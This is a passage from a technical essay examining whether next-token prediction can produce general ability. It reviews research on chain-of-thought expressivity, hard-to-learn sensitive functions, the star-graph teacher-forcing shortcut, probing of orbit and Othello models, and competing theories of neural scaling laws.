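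### Writing the steps down

If a model writes down the new arrangement after each move, it only has to combine that arrangement with the next move, which takes a small lookup table. The model feeds each written token back in at the bottom layer, so the number of dependent steps can grow with the length of the text without any change to the network. The tokens have to record intermediate results, however. Li and colleagues use their theory to explain why, in an earlier experiment, a model that printed only dots before answering did no better than one that answered directly.

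In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a given number of steps adds. Let $\text{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can decide after writing $t(n)$ intermediate tokens, and $\text{TIME}(t(n))$ the set that a Turing machine can decide in about $t(n)$ steps. Then

$$\text{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\text{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\widetilde{\text{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2+n^2\big)$$

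where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. If $t(n)$ can be any power of $n$, both ends become P, so transformers with polynomially many steps decide exactly the problems in P.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About $n$ | Every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can decide, including the five cups |
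| Any power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

To prove the left-hand side, Merrill and Sabharwal have each token record one step of a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer can't store the tape in its weights, so it reconstructs the symbol it needs from these records. It adds up the recorded movements to get the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote then. Li and colleagues have each token compute one gate of a circuit instead, so $T$ tokens can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates, although their construction may use different weights for each input length.

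Merrill and Sabharwal's construction assumes an idealised form of attention and slightly changes the usual normalisation of vectors. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 theorem that comes closer to real models. It shows that transformers with ordinary softmax attention and $\log n$ bits of precision can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they write.

Real models can write only a limited number of tokens. A method that takes $n^2$ steps fits into a window of 256,000 tokens only if the input has at most about 500 tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal thought polynomially many passes through a large transformer would probably be impractical. Another option is to run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews proofs that such looped transformers can do any deterministic computation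 that written steps allow, in the same number of rounds. With only about $\log n$ rounds, they can do strictly more than the same number of written steps allows.

### Malach's theorem and the price of showing the steps

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves a result about learning, not just about whether a suitable model exists. Its model is much simpler than a transformer. It scores each possible next token with a linear function of the text so far and picks the token with the highest score.

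A linear rule needs one intermediate token to compute exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits $a$ and $b$ is 1. The model first writes $c=1$ if $a+b\ge 2$ and $c=0$ otherwise, then answers 1 if $a+b-2c\ge 1$. Each written token acts as one gate, and enough of these gates can reproduce any Turing machine computation, with a number of tokens that grows as a power of the machine's running time. If the training data include the value of every gate, learning splits into linear classification problems with known answers, for which efficient algorithms exist.

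Malach concluded that for any function a Turing machine computes efficiently, there is a dataset with intermediate steps on which a linear next-token predictor learns to approximate it. No algorithm can efficiently learn all such functions from inputs and final answers alone. His proof keeps the chance of any mistake in a chain of 1,000 tokens below 1% by keeping the error on each token below 0.001%.

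Malach defines the length complexity of a family of functions as the smallest number of intermediate tokens that a type of model needs for it. Gradient methods need on the order of $2^n$ steps to learn a parity task on strings of $n$ bits when they are given only the final answers and not told which positions count. With about $\log n$ intermediate tokens, a linear predictor can learn the task efficiently. Malach also found that letting each token be the parity of up to $k$ earlier bits shortens the chain of intermediate tokens to about $n/k$, but the difficulty of learning then grows exponentially with $k$.

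Malach trained an attention-free network with 775 million weights to multiply four-digit numbers, using fully worked examples. It got 96.9% of held-out products exactly right, compared with a reported 5.3% for GPT-4 at the time. He took this as evidence that much of the power of language models comes from next-token training on good data and not from the transformer. The comparison with GPT-4 is uneven because his network only did multiplication, but the result shows how much a simple design can achieve with worked steps.

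Malach also suggested that if some program could achieve general AI, a simple next-token predictor could in theory learn that program from the right data. But the dataset in his proof records the target program's own computations, so one would need the program to produce the data. Human text contains some worked solutions, and many more answers without them. Reinforcement learning can teach models to produce steps missing from human text, though that goes beyond predicting recorded data.

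### Functions that exist but are hard to reach

Even when suitable weights exist, training may fail to find them. The standard example is computing the parity of the whole string, where every position counts. Theorists have found weights that let a transformer do this. Yet transformers trained to answer directly struggle on long strings, while older recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, learn the task easily.

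Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this with average sensitivity. Let $s(x,f)$ be the number of single-bit changes to the string $x$ that change the answer $f(x)$. Then

$$as_n(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}s(x,f)$$

For three bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 3, because flipping any bit changes the output. The average sensitivity is 1.5 for the majority function, which reports whether most bits are 1, and 1 for a function that repeats the first bit. As strings get longer, average sensitivity grows like $n$ for parity but only like $\sqrt n$ for majority.

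Hahn and Rofin then asked how much a transformer's answers change when its weights are shifted slightly in a random direction. They proved that, for answers of +1 and −1 and a network wide enough for its depth, the average squared change is at least about $as_n(f)/n$ on long enough inputs, however small the shift. This ratio is 1 for parity, which is as large a change as replacing every answer with 0, but it shrinks towards zero for majority as inputs get longer. Weights that compute parity on long strings are therefore isolated points, and even a small training step away from them ruins the answers. In experiments, the loss around trained solutions became steeper for parity as the strings got longer, but hardly changed for majority.

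The difficulty comes from length. In Li and colleagues' tests, a single layer was enough to learn parity. Writing down a running parity also removes the difficulty, since each new token then depends on only one earlier result and one input bit. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) cites parity as a task that lies within TC<sup>0</sup> but where steps still help in practice, so steps must help in some way besides adding computing power.

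Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied the sensitivity of individual strings as well as the average. They proved that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely computes a function with at least some low-sensitivity strings, and they conclude from this that functions with no such strings, such as parity, are provably unlearnable. Few everyday language tasks are like this, since changing one letter of an article rarely changes its correct summary. Checksums and other exact calculations over long inputs are much more like parity.

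### What premise 2 contributes

Premise 2 holds for a very wide set of tasks if the model may write out its steps. Sorting and testing for primes can be solved in polynomial time, so a transformer can represent them despite the lack of any task in between. One set of weights can serve for all such tasks, because a single Turing machine can run any program it receives as input, and the prompt can supply the program. The main exceptions are problems that are hard for every known computer, such as solving large planning problems exactly.

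A transformer's ability to represent the tasks is only weak evidence that next-token prediction can learn them. Random transformers can represent a vast range of functions, and so can linear predictors that write enough steps, but neither is a capable assistant. Kolaitis and Sengupta say a central challenge is to connect results about what transformers can express with how trained ones behave. For a model trained by next-token prediction, this connection depends on whether lowering the loss on real text pushes the weights towards procedures that do the tasks, or whether simpler ways of predicting the text are enough to lower it.

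## Whether good prediction requires doing the tasks

Premise 3 holds that a model can't reach a low loss on real text without doing the tasks that the text contains. Gwern made a detailed case for this in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after the release of GPT-3. In the argument, which he calls the pretraining thesis, he follows a model through training and looks at which errors remain at each stage.

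### From letter frequencies to reasoning

Gwern measures the loss in bits per character, not per token. A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits for each character, because a character is one byte and a byte has 256 possible values. The first improvements are easy, because some letters are much more common than others and a space appears about every five characters. Next the model learns which words exist and how punctuation and plurals work, and after that, which words go together. If a passage mentions Jefferson, Washington may soon follow, so the model can give "W" a higher probability and, once the "W" appears, predict the remaining letters with near certainty.

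| What the model has learned | Gwern's rough figure, bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| Frequencies of letters and spaces | 5 |
| Words, punctuation and plurals | 3 to 4 |
| Which words occur together | Just under 3 |
| Sentences that start to make sense, such as "Jefferson was President after Washington" | 2 |
| Text that sounds human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| A person guessing the next character | 0.7 |

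Once a model's loss is below about 2 bits per character, mistakes that any reader would notice add very little to it. Gwern's example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. A model that doesn't understand pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds 1 bit to its total loss on the sentence. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character, consistent with Gwern's figure of under 0.02. Describing someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead is a worse mistake, but avoiding it lowers the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

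The thesis is that once the model has learned everything easier, only these small reductions in prediction loss remain. To achieve them, it must know that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, keep track of who knows what in a plot, and see where an argument is going. Gwern concludes that the last bits are the most valuable. He sees no grounds for denying that a model understood the text if it predicted every string as well as a person could.

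But a model can match people's average loss without matching them on every string, so a human-level average is weak evidence of human-level reasoning. The model can make up for weak reasoning with a better memory for names, facts and phrases. Language models beat people at predicting the next token of web text in a 2022 experiment by Shlegeris and others. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan cite that result and suggest that the models' wider general knowledge may partly explain it.

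### Prediction as compression

Another argument for the thesis uses the link between prediction and compression. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. It gives every possible text its own segment of the line from 0 to 1, whose length is the probability the predictor assigns to the text. The sender transmits a number inside the text's segment, and a receiver with the same predictor can work out the text. Identifying a segment of length $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, plus at most 2 bits for the whole text.

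In the earlier example about Denmark, the probabilities of the last three tokens multiply to 0.1, so the ending takes about 3.3 bits to encode, the sum of the three losses. Conversely, a compressor that stores a text in $\ell$ bits in effect assigns it a probability of $2^{-\ell}$.

Compression suggests why a model would learn a procedure instead of a list of answers. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. Storing each pair's sum in 11 bits takes about 8.9 million bits, whereas a program for column addition fits into a few thousand. The shortest file that can reproduce all the sums therefore contains a program for addition.

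But the training loss counts only the bits needed to encode the text, not the size of the model, so a network with enough spare capacity can keep the table of memorised sums. Gwern admits that a network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that the general method would take, so it memorises first. He expects it to learn the general method once the data contain more arithmetic than any table could hold. He also guesses that a large network averages over many partial solutions in a way that favours simple ones, though he treats the question as unsettled. GPT-3's failures to carry digits in arithmetic are consistent with his account.

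### The last sliver of loss

Rare skills barely affect the average loss. If a model needs some skill once per million tokens, and the skill lowers the loss by 3 bits each time, the average loss falls by only 0.000003 bits per token. A test text of 100,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing no cases that need the skill. If one token in twenty is a comma, predicting each comma 0.00006 bits better would lower the average loss by the same amount.

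The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, based an objection on quantities like these. He split the enthusiasts' argument into four claims. The first is that the loss will keep falling as developers add computing power and data. The second is that it may fall to the entropy of text, the randomness no predictor can remove. The third is that a model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities, including the ability to write a textbook on an advanced branch of mathematics. The fourth is that these abilities arrive early enough in this process to matter.

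He accepted the first three claims and rejected the fourth. Most of the abilities people want might appear only when the loss is very close to the entropy. The thesis would matter a great deal if reaching them took ten times as much computing power, but if it took 10^100 times as much, the thesis could be true and have no practical consequences.

Gwern had similar doubts until GPT-3 changed his mind. He called the thesis "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him, because other methods also solve every problem in theory and need impossibly large computers. He also thought there might not be enough text in the world to teach reasoning this way, or that a model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason.

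Enthusiasts therefore reply that the abilities have already started to appear. Gwern estimated that the loss had halved between GPT-2 and GPT-3, from about 3.3 to 1.73, while the model gained world knowledge and the ability to pick up tasks from a prompt. His comparison mixes units, because the first figure is in bits and the formula behind the second gives nats. In bits, GPT-3's loss is about 2.5, so the drop was closer to a quarter. If anything, this helps his case, because the same new abilities came with a smaller improvement in prediction.

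Nostalgebraist doubted that the abilities were new. On most of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Either prompting failed to show much of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added little. Larger models also get better at identifying the task from the prompt, which is easy to mistake for getting better at the task itself. Prompting can also understate what a model can do, because predicting human text includes predicting human mistakes. When he published the draft in November 2021, he no longer fully endorsed all its claims. He added that a newer method, which tunes the prompt by training, had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size.

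One of his forecasts was that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities, and that little would come of that reasoning. Models that write working code are evidence against this forecast, although post-training may account for part of their success.

The tiny average also makes rare skills look harder to learn than they may be. Training adjusts the weights after each batch, and on a token where the skill matters, lacking it adds the full 3 bits to the loss. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would include about 300,000 such cases. Whether that is enough depends on how training handles rare examples, which premise 4 covers.

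### A shortcut on star graphs

A model can also predict most of the tokens in an answer using the wrong method. During training, it predicts each token after reading the correct tokens before it, which is called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle in which seeing those correct tokens lets a model predict most of the answer without learning to solve the puzzle.

In the puzzle, several paths of numbered points lead out from a centre like the arms of a star. The prompt lists all the links in random order, then names the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Suppose the centre is 7, with one arm running through 12, 40 and 3 and the other through 25, 9 and 61. If the goal is 61, the answer is 7, 25, 9, 61. An easy way to find it is to start at 61, look up which number leads to it, repeat until reaching 7, and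 reverse the result.

Teacher forcing lets the model skip this search. When it has to predict 9, its input already includes the correct 25, so it only needs to find the link that starts at 25. The same lookup then gives 61. Only the choice between 25 and 12 depends on the goal. Once the model has learned the lookup, it learns nothing about searching backwards from the later tokens, so it has to learn the whole search from the first choice alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's cues. They argue that under certain assumptions, learning the search then requires trying exponentially many combinations of operations. With 10 candidate operations and 5 steps, there are 100,000 combinations, and a nearly correct one scores no better than a completely wrong one.

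The researchers trained a small GPT-style model from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and a recurrent model called Mamba, using up to 200,000 puzzles with random labels. The models solved the training puzzles perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, they picked an arm at random, so they were right about half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, except on graphs with many arms, where training was difficult. This confirmed that the models were using the lookup.

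Two changes to the training helped. When the researchers trained the models to write the path backwards from the goal, every step became a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. This fits Malach's result that a hard problem can become learnable when the training data include the steps in a suitable order. The researchers also tried hiding the correct answer tokens during training, so that the model had to work out the whole path from the graph. On most graphs, the models then couldn't fit even the training data. On some easier ones, they did well on new puzzles too, and they learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

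In later work on the puzzle, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites evidence that a GPT-style transformer can represent the solution, but its introduction leaves open whether teacher forcing can teach that solution. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again found only chance-level accuracy. According to *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025), however, the puzzle is an extreme case that other transformer designs can solve, and predicting several tokens at once can reduce the cheating.

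A model that fails to do the task in this puzzle doesn't reach the lowest possible loss. With five arms of four nodes each, a model that has to guess the arm has an average loss of at least 2.3 bits on the first node, or 0.58 bits per node, whereas a model that searches backwards has a loss of zero. So the result counts more against premise 4, that training reaches the lowest possible loss, than against premise 3. But it shows that a model can get three quarters of the tokens right without planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories, where a writer has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it, but they concede this is hard to test.

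### Equal losses, different models

Even the lowest possible loss does not fully determine a model's behaviour, a situation statisticians call non-identifiability. Suppose the training data consist of counting sequences such as "7 8 9 10", and no number exceeds 999. A model that always adds one and a model that restarts at 0 after 999 have the same loss on these data, and more data of the same kind would never distinguish them.

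The same problem arises when the telling cases are rare but not absent. If two models differ only on a fraction $q$ of tokens, and by at most $b$ bits on each, then

$$|L_1-L_2|\le qb$$

If two models' losses differ only on one in a billion tokens, and by 20 bits on each, their average losses are within 0.00000002 bits per token of each other. Even so, one model may nearly always be right on those rare tokens while the other is nearly always wrong.

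Which of the two models training produces depends on the biases of the network and the training method, as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest. A preference for simple rules, like the one Goldblum and colleagues found, would favour the model that always adds one, but this preference can't come from the loss.

### Orbits without gravity

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether an accurate predictor has found the rule behind its data, because Kepler described them decades before Newton explained them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They converted the planets' positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens. For solar systems outside its training data, the model's predictions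 accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position and were significantly better than assuming each planet stays where it is.

Newton's law makes the force between the sun and a planet proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of their distance:

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

If the model had learned this law, it should have needed only a little more training to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on a larger set of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. The formulas were nonsense, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The search found the correct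 law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The researchers found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained models on lists of moves, and the models' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time. When they fine-tuned one of these models to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal next moves, which is all a model needs to predict legal moves. Across the models tested, those that relied more on the true board also did better when fine-tuned on new questions about it, such as which player had more pieces.

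*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to the way the orbit study turned positions into tokens. Each token covered a small range of positions, and tokens for neighbouring ranges started out with unrelated vectors, so the model had to learn that they were close together. The trained model represented a circular orbit as a set of fuzzy clouds. The researchers therefore gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and trained them to minimise the distance between predicted and true positions. This is a form of next-step prediction, but not next-token prediction in the usual sense.

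Models that could see 100 earlier positions, which Liu and colleagues call Keplerian, stored the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. Models that could see only the last two positions, which they call Newtonian, stored the force almost perfectly and the dimensions less well. A linear readout of the models' internal numbers accounted for 99.9% of the variation in force in the Newtonian models and about 90% in the Keplerian ones. In this experiment, the Keplerian models made more accurate predictions despite representing the force less well, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

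A readout of this kind shows that a model contains some information, but not that the model uses that information. The orbit data also never required the model to output a force. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, so Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict every position, and the model did the task its data contained. These experiments are consistent with premise 3 if it means only that accurate predictions require correct outputs on the tasks in the data. They refute the stronger claim that accurate prediction requires finding the law that generated the data. People often rely on that stronger claim when they expect a model to handle new tasks.

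### Errors that compound

All these results concern what a model learns. A separate objection concerns what happens when it writes a long answer and has to build on its own mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute one version to LeCun, among others. If each token has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens has no errors is about

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

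With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 200 tokens contains at least one mistake about 87% of the time.

The formula assumes that only one answer is correct and that a mistake can't be undone, but many answers can be worded in more than one way, and a model may notice a mistake and correct it. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that if the model is 99% accurate at each step, a separate program can check the steps and go back when one is wrong.

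Suppose the 200 tokens form 20 steps of 10 tokens each, so that each step is right about 90% of the time. With a perfect checker, the model needs about 22 attempts at single steps to get the whole answer right. If the checker accepts every correct step but misses one wrong step in twenty, the answer contains an error only about 10% of the time. These figures assume that each attempt is independent of the last, so retrying won't help a model that makes the same mistake every time. The star-graph models fail for this sort of reason, since they never learned to choose the first step. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects the two problems by pointing out that after a wrong first choice, the model has to continue from a kind of text it never saw in training.

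Training can also prepare a model for its own mistakes. When Liu and colleagues first trained their orbit models on exact coordinates, small errors grew, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the earlier positions during training made the predicted orbits much more stable, because the models learned to continue from slightly wrong positions. LeCun's argument therefore holds for a model that can't recover from errors, but not for next-token prediction in general.

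### What accurate prediction guarantees for later tasks

In a theoretical paper from late summer 2026, the statistician Shulei Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, worked out what low prediction error does guarantee. His model has one vector $E_v$ for each token $v$ and one vector $\Theta(X)$ that summarises the context $X$. The probability of a token depends on how well the two match:

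$$\hat p(v\mid X)\propto e^{E_v\cdot\Theta(X)}$$

Wang measures the prediction error $\epsilon_p$ as the average gap, in nats, between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss.

His first guarantee concerns the text that a model generates. He assumes that each context has at most $k$ plausible next tokens, each with a true probability of at least $1/k$. He also assumes that no kind of context is more than $C$ times as common in generated text as in the training data, which limits how far the model can drift after a mistake. The share of plausible tokens is then at least

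$$1-C\epsilon_p$$

With an error of 0.01 nats and $C=2$, at least 98% of the generated tokens are plausible. A plausible token is one that could occur in the recorded text, so it may still be part of a wrong answer.

Accurate pretraining also makes post-training easier, because post-training can choose among the $k$ plausible tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. Wang bounds how far the resulting model's reward falls short of the best possible. One term in that bound shrinks from the logarithm of the vocabulary size to the logarithm of $k$, or from 10.8 to 3.0 for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and $k=20$.

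Wang's guarantee for classification has a larger condition, which is that the labels must match the evidence that likely next tokens provide. Suppose someone trains a linear classifier on the context vectors to label words, for example as places or people. The classifier's extra errors depend on this match, as well as on the prediction error, the number of labelled examples, and how closely the model groups words that indicate the same label. After "traveled to", the likely words are mostly places, so the match is good. If the label were the parity of the number of letters in the context, the likely words would give almost no information about it. Better prediction doesn't improve the match, so the theorem gives no guarantee for tasks whose answers have little to do with which words come next.

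Equally good predictors can also differ in how useful they are for later tasks. Doubling every context vector and halving every token vector leaves all the predictions unchanged. More drastic changes of coordinates also preserve the predictions, and some stretch the vectors so unevenly that the distances between them reflect little about meaning. Wang shows that reusing the same block of layers several times favours better-behaved coordinates. This preference comes from the network's design, as it did with the short memory of the Newtonian models.

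The guarantees are weakest for rare words. Wang proved that tokens used in similar contexts get similar vectors, and in a small simulation with 48 token types, the distances between groups of vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the true differences in context. But the theorem allows for an error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_p}{p(v)}}$$

where $p(v)$ is the frequency of the rarer of the two tokens being compared. If that token occurs once per million tokens and the prediction error is 0.01 nats, the allowance is 100 on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1, so the theorem says nothing about it. Bringing the allowance down to 0.1 would require a prediction error of 0.00000001 nats.

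## How scale brings in rare tasks

Premise 4 is that training at a feasible scale reaches a low loss, even on rare tasks. Developers can forecast fairly well how the average loss will fall as they add parameters and data. But the forecast is a single number for all the text, so developers can't tell from it which tasks a larger model will have learned.

### The scaling law

The usual formula gives the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens as

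$$L(N,D)=L_0+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The first term, $L_0$, is the entropy of the text. The second is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited data. Researchers estimate the constants by training many models of different sizes and fitting the formula to their losses.

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly the size and data terms shrink as parameters and tokens increase. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, quotes values of 0.34 and 0.28 from the 2022 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, and 0.35 and 0.37 from a later reanalysis. With the first pair, halving the size term takes about 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as many tokens.

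Unlimited data would remove the third term but not the second. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) use this to argue that a large model can learn things a small one never will. Suppose that compute is proportional to $N\times D$ and that a developer divides it between model size and data to minimise the loss. The data term is then $\alpha/\beta$ times the size term, so the loss above $L_0$ is $(1+\alpha/\beta)A/N^{\alpha}$. A smaller model of size $N_s$ still has a loss of $A/N_s^{\alpha}$ above $L_0$, even with unlimited data. With the original Chinchilla exponents, a model about ten times larger therefore reaches a loss that the smaller one can't match with any amount of data. With the reanalysed exponents, about seven times larger is enough. Huang and colleagues use another pair of exponents, and the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact values, but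 it does require the formula to hold far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it.

### A finer map of a smooth surface

Researchers still dispute why the loss follows a power law. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network divides a smooth data manifold into ever smaller pieces. For a language model, the manifold consists of the features of a context that matter for the next token, so each point is a context, not a whole task.

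If the manifold has $d$ dimensions, dividing it into cubes with sides of length $s$ takes about $s^{-d}$ cubes, and the number of parameters has to grow in proportion. Many networks fit a flat piece to the data within each cube. The error of a flat fit to a smooth function shrinks like $s^2$, and the extra loss behaves like the square of a small error, so

$$L-L_0\propto s^4\propto N^{-4/d}$$

Halving the sides reduces the extra loss by a factor of 16. This takes 16 times as many parameters in four dimensions and 256 times as many in eight.

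Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training networks to imitate other networks that had random weights and between 2 and 19 input features. They estimated $d$ from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained networks' last hidden layer, and it closely matched $4/\alpha$. The match was poor for language, where an exponent of 0.076 for GPT-type models implied about 53 dimensions but the measured dimension was at least 90. That exponent is much lower than Chinchilla's 0.34, partly because it came from an earlier fit without the $L_0$ term. Using Chinchilla's exponent makes the mismatch worse, since it implies only about 12 dimensions.

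Sharma and Kaplan treat $4/d$ as a lower limit on the exponent, because a function with a simple structure is easier to learn than a typical smooth one. For example, if the data combine several independent parts, a network can learn each part separately, and only the part with the most dimensions limits its progress, as their experiments confirmed. Language must have some structure of this kind if its manifold has 90 dimensions. Otherwise the exponent would be about 0.044, and halving the extra loss would take about six million times as many parameters.

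### A list of skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derived the same kind of curve without a smooth surface. They assume that prediction requires a long list of separate skills and facts, each of which a network has either learned or not. Networks learn the most frequently useful ones first, and the $k$-th skill on the list helps with a share of tokens

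$$p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

A model that has learned only the first $n$ skills has extra loss on every token that needs a later one. Summed over the later skills, this extra loss is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the parameter count $N$, so the extra loss is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, which is the scaling law for model size.

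Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn each skill, so learning a skill that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as much text. With $\alpha=0.34$, learning ten times as many skills takes ten times the parameters and about 22 times the data, and removes about 54% of the extra loss. The text also has to be new, because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, further passes over the same text add no new rare skills.

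To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 tasks, some far more frequent than others. Each task was to compute the parity of three particular bits out of 100. The networks learned each task fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. Parity tasks have no close neighbours, so the networks had no smooth map of tasks to refine, and a smooth scaling curve is therefore not evidence that such a map exists.

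The evidence from real language models is weaker. In Pythia, a family of open models, the loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens draw on many skills at once. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest model's weights would change to predict each one better. Some groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, whereas the theory predicted −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is compatible with the theory but too imprecise to test it well. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and concede that a smooth process might explain scaling more simply.

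The theory also predicts that the data exponent should be $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. With the reanalysed Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 for model size, that gives 0.26, well below the measured 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. It proposes a model in which skills are learned one after another, like falling dominoes, but doesn't claim that this fully describes scaling. Frequency may not be the only thing that determines the order in which skills are learned. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill, and in which language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

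A third explanation needs neither a list of skills nor a manifold dimension. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that words far apart in a text are only weakly related. With little data, a model can't distinguish these weak relations from chance, so it makes good use of only the last few tokens. More data lets it use a longer stretch of context. If relations between tokens weaken with distance $n$ like $n^{-\beta}$, and the benefit still to be had from longer contexts shrinks like $n^{-\gamma}$, then the extra loss falls with data as

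$$L-L_0\propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

where this $\beta$ describes the text and is different from the one in the scaling law. Cagnetta and colleagues measured both quantities in a collection of children's stories and in Wikipedia articles. Their predictions agreed well with the losses of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained on the same texts, without any constants adjusted to fit. So the power law by itself can't settle whether larger models are refining a surface, adding skills or reading further back.

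### Islands and continents

Brill's model shows how some data could be described by a smooth surface and other data by a list of skills. The model treats every possible input as a point on a grid with many dimensions, and links two neighbouring points if the same procedure gives the right answer for both. Two similar requests for a sonnet might be linked, but a request for a sonnet and a chess position would not be. Brill assumes that the links are random, because the format of the input to a general-purpose learner has no special relation to the structure of the tasks. The clusters of linked points can then be described with percolation theory, which physicists use to study how fluids seep through porous rock.

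With few links, the grid contains many separate clusters. Above a critical share of links, one giant cluster, which corresponds to Sharma and Kaplan's manifold, holds most of the points. Near the critical share, cluster sizes follow a power law. In a space of six or more dimensions, the second largest cluster is about a quarter of the size of the largest, and the third about a ninth. A network's progress depends on how many clusters it has reached if it learns each cluster's procedure quickly, as in the skill model, but on how finely it can map the largest few if each procedure is hard to learn.

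Brill suggests that the variety of things language models do is evidence of islands. He cites a study of many human languages that found almost disconnected clusters of related concepts. The hypothesis still has to be tested on text, since his experiments used simulated clusters and a simple method that predicts from the nearest known point. His theory predicts a data exponent of 0.5, higher than either Chinchilla estimate. He takes the gap to mean that language models could learn more efficiently, though it could equally mean that the theory doesn't fit language.

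Islands weaken the idea of a dense map of all tasks, because they leave the same gaps as separate smooth patches do. If chess were on a separate island from sonnets, learning more about sonnets would not help a model learn chess. Points with no links at all are a bigger problem, because a model can only memorise their answers.

A single huge cluster would join the tasks together, but well above the critical share of links, its dimension rises towards that of the whole space. Brill notes that learning it then becomes very inefficient, which was also the difficulty in the covering calculation for a ten-dimensional cube. Brill expects useful datasets to lie near the critical share, where a few large clusters have a low dimension. A language model could then learn several large groups of tasks well, but many small tasks would fall outside all of them.

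### Counting facts and words

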